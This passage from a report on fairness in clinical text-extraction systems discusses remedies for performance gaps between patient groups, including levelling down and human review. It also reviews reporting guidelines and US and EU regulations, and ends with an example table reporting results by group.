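Developers can also change the score at which the model reports a fact, without changing the model itself. Lowering this cutoff for group B finds more of that group's facts but adds false positives. Adjusting the cutoff worked well for the opioid classifier and for Xue and colleagues' model of stigmatizing language.

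The hospital then has to know each patient's group whenever it runs the system, and two patients with identical notes can get different results. Some hospitals may find this unacceptable even if it makes error rates more equal.

Different cutoffs for different kinds of fact avoid both problems. Otter, ELiRF-UPV and MedMBZ handled the nine decision categories separately in some way, for instance by correcting the category after the first pass, and all three finished in the top five. Elgaar and colleagues conclude that a single set of cutoffs suits such varied categories poorly. Handling a difficult category better would most help whichever group has more facts in that category, and the system would not need to know which group a patient belongs to. But these teams' gaps were no smaller than those of CUAMC and LAMAR, so the gain may be mainly in average performance.

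### Deleting gendered words

If gendered words influence a model, one possible solution is to remove them from the notes. Minot and colleagues, in a study discussed in a review by Anadria and colleagues, deleted the words most strongly associated with one gender. These included pronouns, but also clinical terms such as "prostate" and "hysterectomy".

Removing these words takes some useful clues from a model that predicts an outcome, but it removes the very facts an extraction system is supposed to find. A system can't return "hysterectomy" from a note that no longer contains the word, so recall for that fact falls to zero. The damage also differs by sex, because men's notes lose mentions of prostate conditions and women's notes lose mentions of hysterectomies. Counterfactual tests on the edited notes wouldn't detect this damage.

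Replacing only pronouns and titles from a fixed list would do less harm, but it can still alter statements that contain a pronoun, such as the advice to call if "her ankles swell". It also shifts the position of every later word. MedExACT required positions in the original text, so a team that edited the notes would have had to convert the positions in every answer back. The benefit is also uncertain, because many other words can carry the same information, as Adam and colleagues found for race.

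Anadria and colleagues complain that most studies of fairness in clinical text don't explain why they chose their remedy. They recommend finding the source of a bias before choosing a remedy. Deleting pronouns might help if a counterfactual test shows that pronouns change the output, but it can't recover facts that a system misses because of unfamiliar abbreviations.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

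A hospital can have staff check the least certain extractions, such as those with scores close to the cutoff or those where several models give different results. A hospital using a system like LAMAR's could send a reviewer every span that only one of the three versions marked.

Whether this review narrows a gap depends on how many of each group's misses are flagged as doubtful. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 facts, and the system misses 100 of A's and 200 of B's. If half of each group's misses are flagged and reviewers correct them all, recall rises to 95% for A and 90% for B, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. But if only a quarter of B's misses are flagged, review recovers 50 facts in each group, recall rises to 95% and 85%, and the gap stays at 10 points.

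The second outcome is likely if the system fails on group B because it doesn't recognize the wording. A system that hasn't learned that "WIC" indicates food insecurity will miss it without flagging any uncertainty. To catch such misses, reviewers would also need to read a random sample of each group's notes in full. This is slow, but it also provides the data needed to estimate recall by group.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse

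Any of these repairs can narrow a gap by lowering the scores of the better-served group, which philosophers and fairness researchers call levelling down. Here are two invented repairs of a system for two groups of equal size:

| Version | Recall, group A | Recall, group B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 85% |
| Repair 1 | 81% | 80% | 1 point | 80.5% |
| Repair 2 | 91% | 86% | 5 points | 88.5% |

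Repair 1 finds no more facts about group B and misses 9 more of every 100 facts about group A, yet it would look far better in a paper that reported only the gap. If the facts are drug allergies, the repair puts some group A patients in more danger and makes nobody safer.

This can happen unintentionally. When developers add a penalty for differences between groups to the training loss, the model can often reduce the penalty most easily by ignoring clues that help only with group A. Raising group A's cutoff has the same effect.

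The MedExACT leaderboard shows that a gap can be misleading on its own. A run called shahrin had a Base of 0.274, less than half that of third-placed Otter. Its lowest-scoring group was 1.9 points below Base, while Otter's was 2.3 points below. Ranking by gap alone would put shahrin above Otter, although Otter scored at least 20 points higher in every group.

Under MedExACT's formula, levelling down by only making a better-served group worse reduces the final score, because it lowers Base and can't raise the lowest group's score. However, a change that lowers Base by 1 point and raises the lowest group's score by 2 points raises the final score by half a point. Many people would accept that trade for a group that is far behind, but readers can't tell from the final score whether a team has made it. A final score of 0.596 could come from a Base of 0.604 and a lowest group of 0.589, as CUAMC's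 did, or from 0.650 and 0.542.

*KAISEN* (2026), a method for checking clinical risk models by patient group, reports several measures side by side for a similar reason. In a test on synthetic patients, the repair that improved calibration did not reliably make error rates more equal, and a single fairness score would have hidden this conflict.

Repair 1 could suit researchers who want to compare how common a problem is in two groups. They need similar error rates more than high recall, and recalls of 81% and 80% would barely distort the comparison. But they could do equally well by correcting the original system's figures for each group's error rates, which would keep the correct extractions about group A that Repair 1 discards.

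Developers can reveal levelling down by publishing each group's recall and precision before and after a fix, with the number of patients used to calculate each figure. In the invented example, a reader would see that group A fell from 90% to 81% while group B stayed at 80%.

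## What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

Most regulations on medical AI are written for tools that help someone make a decision about a patient. Extraction software often only fills a database, so many of these regulations don't apply to it. Guidelines for researchers and developers cover more extraction software, but they are voluntary unless a journal, funder or customer requires them.

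### Voluntary guidelines

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies of models that diagnose or predict. It asks authors to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key sociodemographic groups, and to explain whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across groups. That explanation is useful for clinical notes because annotators may make more mistakes on one group's notes than on another's. The checklist covers the opioid classifier, which detects a condition, but arguably not a tagger that marks "Lives alone". TRIPOD-LLM, a companion from 2025, suits extraction better because it covers language models used for tasks such as text processing and classification. Researchers could follow TRIPOD-LLM for the extraction task and use TRIPOD+AI's subgroup item to report scores for each group.

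The STANDING Together recommendations, also from 2024, are about datasets. Under them, dataset creators should document which groups a dataset contains and which are missing, and its users should check performance in the groups that matter for the intended use. Such documentation for MedDec would show what happened to the patients with no recorded language.

Flatiron Health, a company that sells data from cancer patients' records, has proposed a framework called VALID for data extracted by language models. It compares the model's output with experts' answers for each variable, checks for implausible or contradictory entries, and repeats known analyses with the extracted data. It also recommends splitting the scores by demographic group. VALID fits extraction more closely than the other guidelines do, but Flatiron sells the kind of product that the framework is meant to judge.

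The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, offers developers a model card template that includes space for fairness results. A model card is a short standard description of an AI tool. CHAI's *Datasets* lists the MedDec dataset for work on discharge summaries and describes its decision types and diseases, but not its patient groups. A developer who picked MedDec from that list could easily overlook how few of its summaries are about patients who are not proficient in English.

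### The US nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Medicare payments now count as federal money (DLA Piper, 2024), so the rule applies to nearly every US hospital. Since July 2024, hospitals may not discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

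eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines a patient care decision support tool as anything a hospital uses "to support clinical decision-making". A system that tells nurses which patients live alone probably qualifies. One that only fills a research registry probably doesn't, although the regulation counts research as a health program, so the general ban on discrimination still applies to the research itself. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* says that automated medical coding is also outside the definition, even though software that assigns codes from notes works much like an extraction system. The same software can therefore be covered or not, depending on who uses its output. For example, if a hospital starts sending alerts based on its research registry, the extraction system behind the registry may become a decision support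 tool.

The regulation doesn't define an input variable, so it is also unclear whether a clinical note that begins "74-year-old woman", as the invented note does, counts as an input that measures sex or age. The question is harder for race, because a model can often detect it from notes that never state it, as Adam and colleagues found.

Hospitals have a lot of freedom in how they comply. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), guidance from the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights, suggests auditing a tool's performance in real use but doesn't require it. The office expects more from a large hospital with technical staff than from a small provider. For new tools, it suggests testing whether the output varies with the tool's measurement of race, sex or another protected characteristic. For extraction, this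 would be a counterfactual test, which can't detect gaps caused by wording.

The rule on decision support tools is still in force, but its enforcement has become less certain. A court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). HHS can't enforce those parts on behalf of transgender patients, the group for whom Xue and colleagues found a large gap in false positives.

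A second change may affect protections based on race and national origin. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, one of the laws Section 1557 builds on (HHS, 2026). A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Performance gaps in extraction are almost always disparate impacts. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, says the change took effect immediately. The change didn't rewrite the Section 1557 rule, so it is hard to predict how HHS would now treat an unintended gap by race.

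### The certification rule that ends in December

A 2024 regulation called HTI-1 came closer to requiring disclosure by group. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified electronic record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists training data and demographic validation results among these facts. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals used certified software when HHS announced HTI-1, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

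Much extraction software never fell under HTI-1. The office in charge, ONC (the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology), defines predictive decision support as technology that learns relationships from training data and supports decisions with a prediction, classification or similar output. A trained tagger that feeds an alert could qualify, but hand-written extraction rules couldn't. Developers decided which of their own tools qualified. They also didn't have to describe tools they hadn't supplied, so a language model that a hospital set up on its own was exempt. HTI-1 had a separate category for decision support based on rules and guidelines, but HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that this left out software running outside a user's normal workflow. An overnight job that fills a database would be a typical example.

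In October 2026, ONC issued a new rule, HTI-5, that removes both the requirement to disclose the 31 facts and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with a few parts following on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's report to Congress on the rule. The original proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, and Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that ONC justified dropping the model cards partly on the grounds that their clinical usefulness had not been demonstrated. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the model cards.

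ONC also no longer requires certified software to support fields for gender identity or pronouns, which makes some comparisons harder. Hospitals can still record this information, but researchers may have to search the notes for it more often, as Xue and colleagues did.

### The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, generally software meant to help diagnose or treat patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of AI devices test performance in subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and clinical site, and report the uncertainty in the results. Software that only turns notes into a research table usually isn't a device, so its developer wouldn't submit these results to the FDA.

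The FDA can still encounter that software's errors when a drug company uses the table as evidence. In its 2024 guidance on data from electronic records, the FDA asks companies to explain how they validated extraction algorithms and to consider how misclassified data could bias a study. A company that knows only the overall accuracy can't properly assess that bias in a comparison between patient groups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks having its evidence questioned.

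### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more explicit requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must use data that represent the intended patients well enough, examine the data for bias, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Their instructions to users must include, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people.

None of this applies to extraction systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the high-risk requirements. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains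 that the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help European developers who have avoided testing by ethnicity because they weren't sure it was legal to use the data.

Even after those dates, many extraction systems may not have to meet the requirements. The Act's high-risk categories include medical devices that need outside certification, as well as certain listed uses such as emergency triage. For the listed uses, it exempts systems that perform a "narrow procedural task". The Act's example is turning unstructured data into structured data, so the exemption could cover some extraction systems. But it excludes systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating their health. A developer whose system builds a list of illnesses for each patient in a triage queue would therefore be unwise to rely on the exemption.

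### Testing without publishing

A hospital can test its system, find a 15-point gap and tell nobody. A developer can also publish scores for every group that reveal little, for instance by choosing F1 when recall is what matters. The table separates the two duties:

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Testing by group | Disclosure by group | Tool that only fills a database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule | Hospitals, other providers and insurers with federal funding | Reasonable efforts, no set test | None required | Probably outside |
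| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified record software | No set measure | To the software's users | Outside |
| FDA draft device guidance | Makers of AI medical devices | Recommended | Recommended, mainly to the FDA | Usually outside |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Developers of high-risk systems | Data must be checked for bias | To users, when appropriate | Often outside |

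In the US, a developer can therefore sell a system that fills hospital databases without telling anyone its recall for any patient group.

### Should reporting by group be mandatory?

One argument for mandatory reporting is that hospitals are responsible for tools they can't inspect. ONC justified ending model cards partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) argues that the cards' real readers were the staff who buy tools and check their safety, as did some public comments on the rule. ONC's explanation of HTI-1 supports this argument, because it allowed hospitals to limit the model card functions to a small set of chosen users.

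ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. But the FDA doesn't review most software of this kind, and the civil rights office advises hospitals to comply with the nondiscrimination rule by asking vendors about their tools. In judging a hospital's efforts, the office may consider whether the developer supplied information about possible discrimination. If developers disclose less, hospitals will have fewer warnings to act on and may also be held responsible for less.

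Hospitals can still demand scores for each patient group in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. This is realistic for a large health system, but a rural hospital with only one possible supplier has little bargaining power. Leaving disclosure to contracts would therefore probably help the patients of large hospitals most.

Public records can also reveal problems that vendors have no reason to advertise. Medicare is testing AI tools that decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, rising to 84% after human review. Nonalgorithmic notes that the public learned this only because the government had checked and kept records. These figures aren't split by patient group and don't concern extraction.

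The most practical objection to group scores is their cost. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of group scores. Annotation is probably the largest expense. In the earlier example, detecting a drop in recall from 90% to 85% took about 99 notes per group, so five racial groups would need about 500. If two annotators each spent 20 minutes on every note, they would need more than 330 hours in total, before settling any disagreements. Many small hospitals couldn't afford this, and some don't have 99 patients in each group.

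In its comments on the nondiscrimination rule, the American Hospital Association warned that regulation should not "over-deter" the use of beneficial algorithms. A hospital that fears a lawsuit over a published gap in performance between patient groups might abandon a useful system and go back to billing codes, which could miss even more about the same patients. It might also stop recording patients' race or language. Publishing results for very small groups can also put patients' confidentiality at risk.

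These objections are much stronger against requiring this of every hospital than against requiring it of developers. A company with 50 customers can spread the cost of annotation and combine small groups from several hospitals, which also protects confidentiality. Hospitals would still need a smaller local check, since performance in the breast cancer study varied more between registries than between patient groups. Developers could sensibly be required to publish recall and precision by group from several hospitals, withhold very small counts, and report how many patients have no group label. The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer, but a rule could reduce it by protecting hospitals that find a gap and act on it.

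### A reporting table for one system

Suppose that a hospital with 10,000 patients uses a system to extract social circumstances from notes. Experts annotate one note for each of 460 patients, deliberately including more patients who speak a language other than English. Interviewers then ask 220 of these patients about the same circumstances. The documentation rate is the share of the facts reported in the interviews that also appear in the patient's note. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for a correlation of 0.1 between facts about the same patient:

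| Recorded language | Patients in hospital | Patients tested | Facts in their notes | Recall | Precision | Patients interviewed | Documentation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,000 | 200 | 800 | 90% (88–92) | 93% (91–95) | 100 | 80% (76–84) |
| Other language | 1,500 | 200 | 600 | 82% (79–85) | 92% (89–94) | 100 | 60% (55–65) |
| Not recorded | 1,500 | 60 | 180 | 80% (74–86) | 90% (85–95) | 20 | 60% (49–71) |
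| All, weighted to the hospital's mix | 10,000 | 460 | 1,580 | 88% (86–90) | 93% (91–94) | 220 | 74% (71–77) |

Recall is 8 points lower for patients who speak another language than for English speakers, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 12 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Precision is nearly equal between the two groups.

The hospital has no language recorded for 15% of its patients. The gap in recall would be about 7 points if they all spoke English and about 9 if they all spoke another language, so the missing labels don't change the conclusion here, though they could if the gap were smaller.

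Documentation matters more than extraction in this hospital. Multiplying the documentation rate by recall gives the share of patient-reported circumstances that the database captures, which is 72% for English speakers and 49% for patients who speak another language. The developer can work on the 8-point gap in recall, but the hospital has to deal with the 20-point gap in documentation, perhaps by providing more interpreters or asking every patient the same questions.

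The hospital would need similar rows for sex, age and race. Below the table, it should state the matching rule, the annotators' agreement in each group, and the version of the model and prompt. If the vendor replaces the model, the documentation rates remain valid, but the hospital has to measure recall and precision again.
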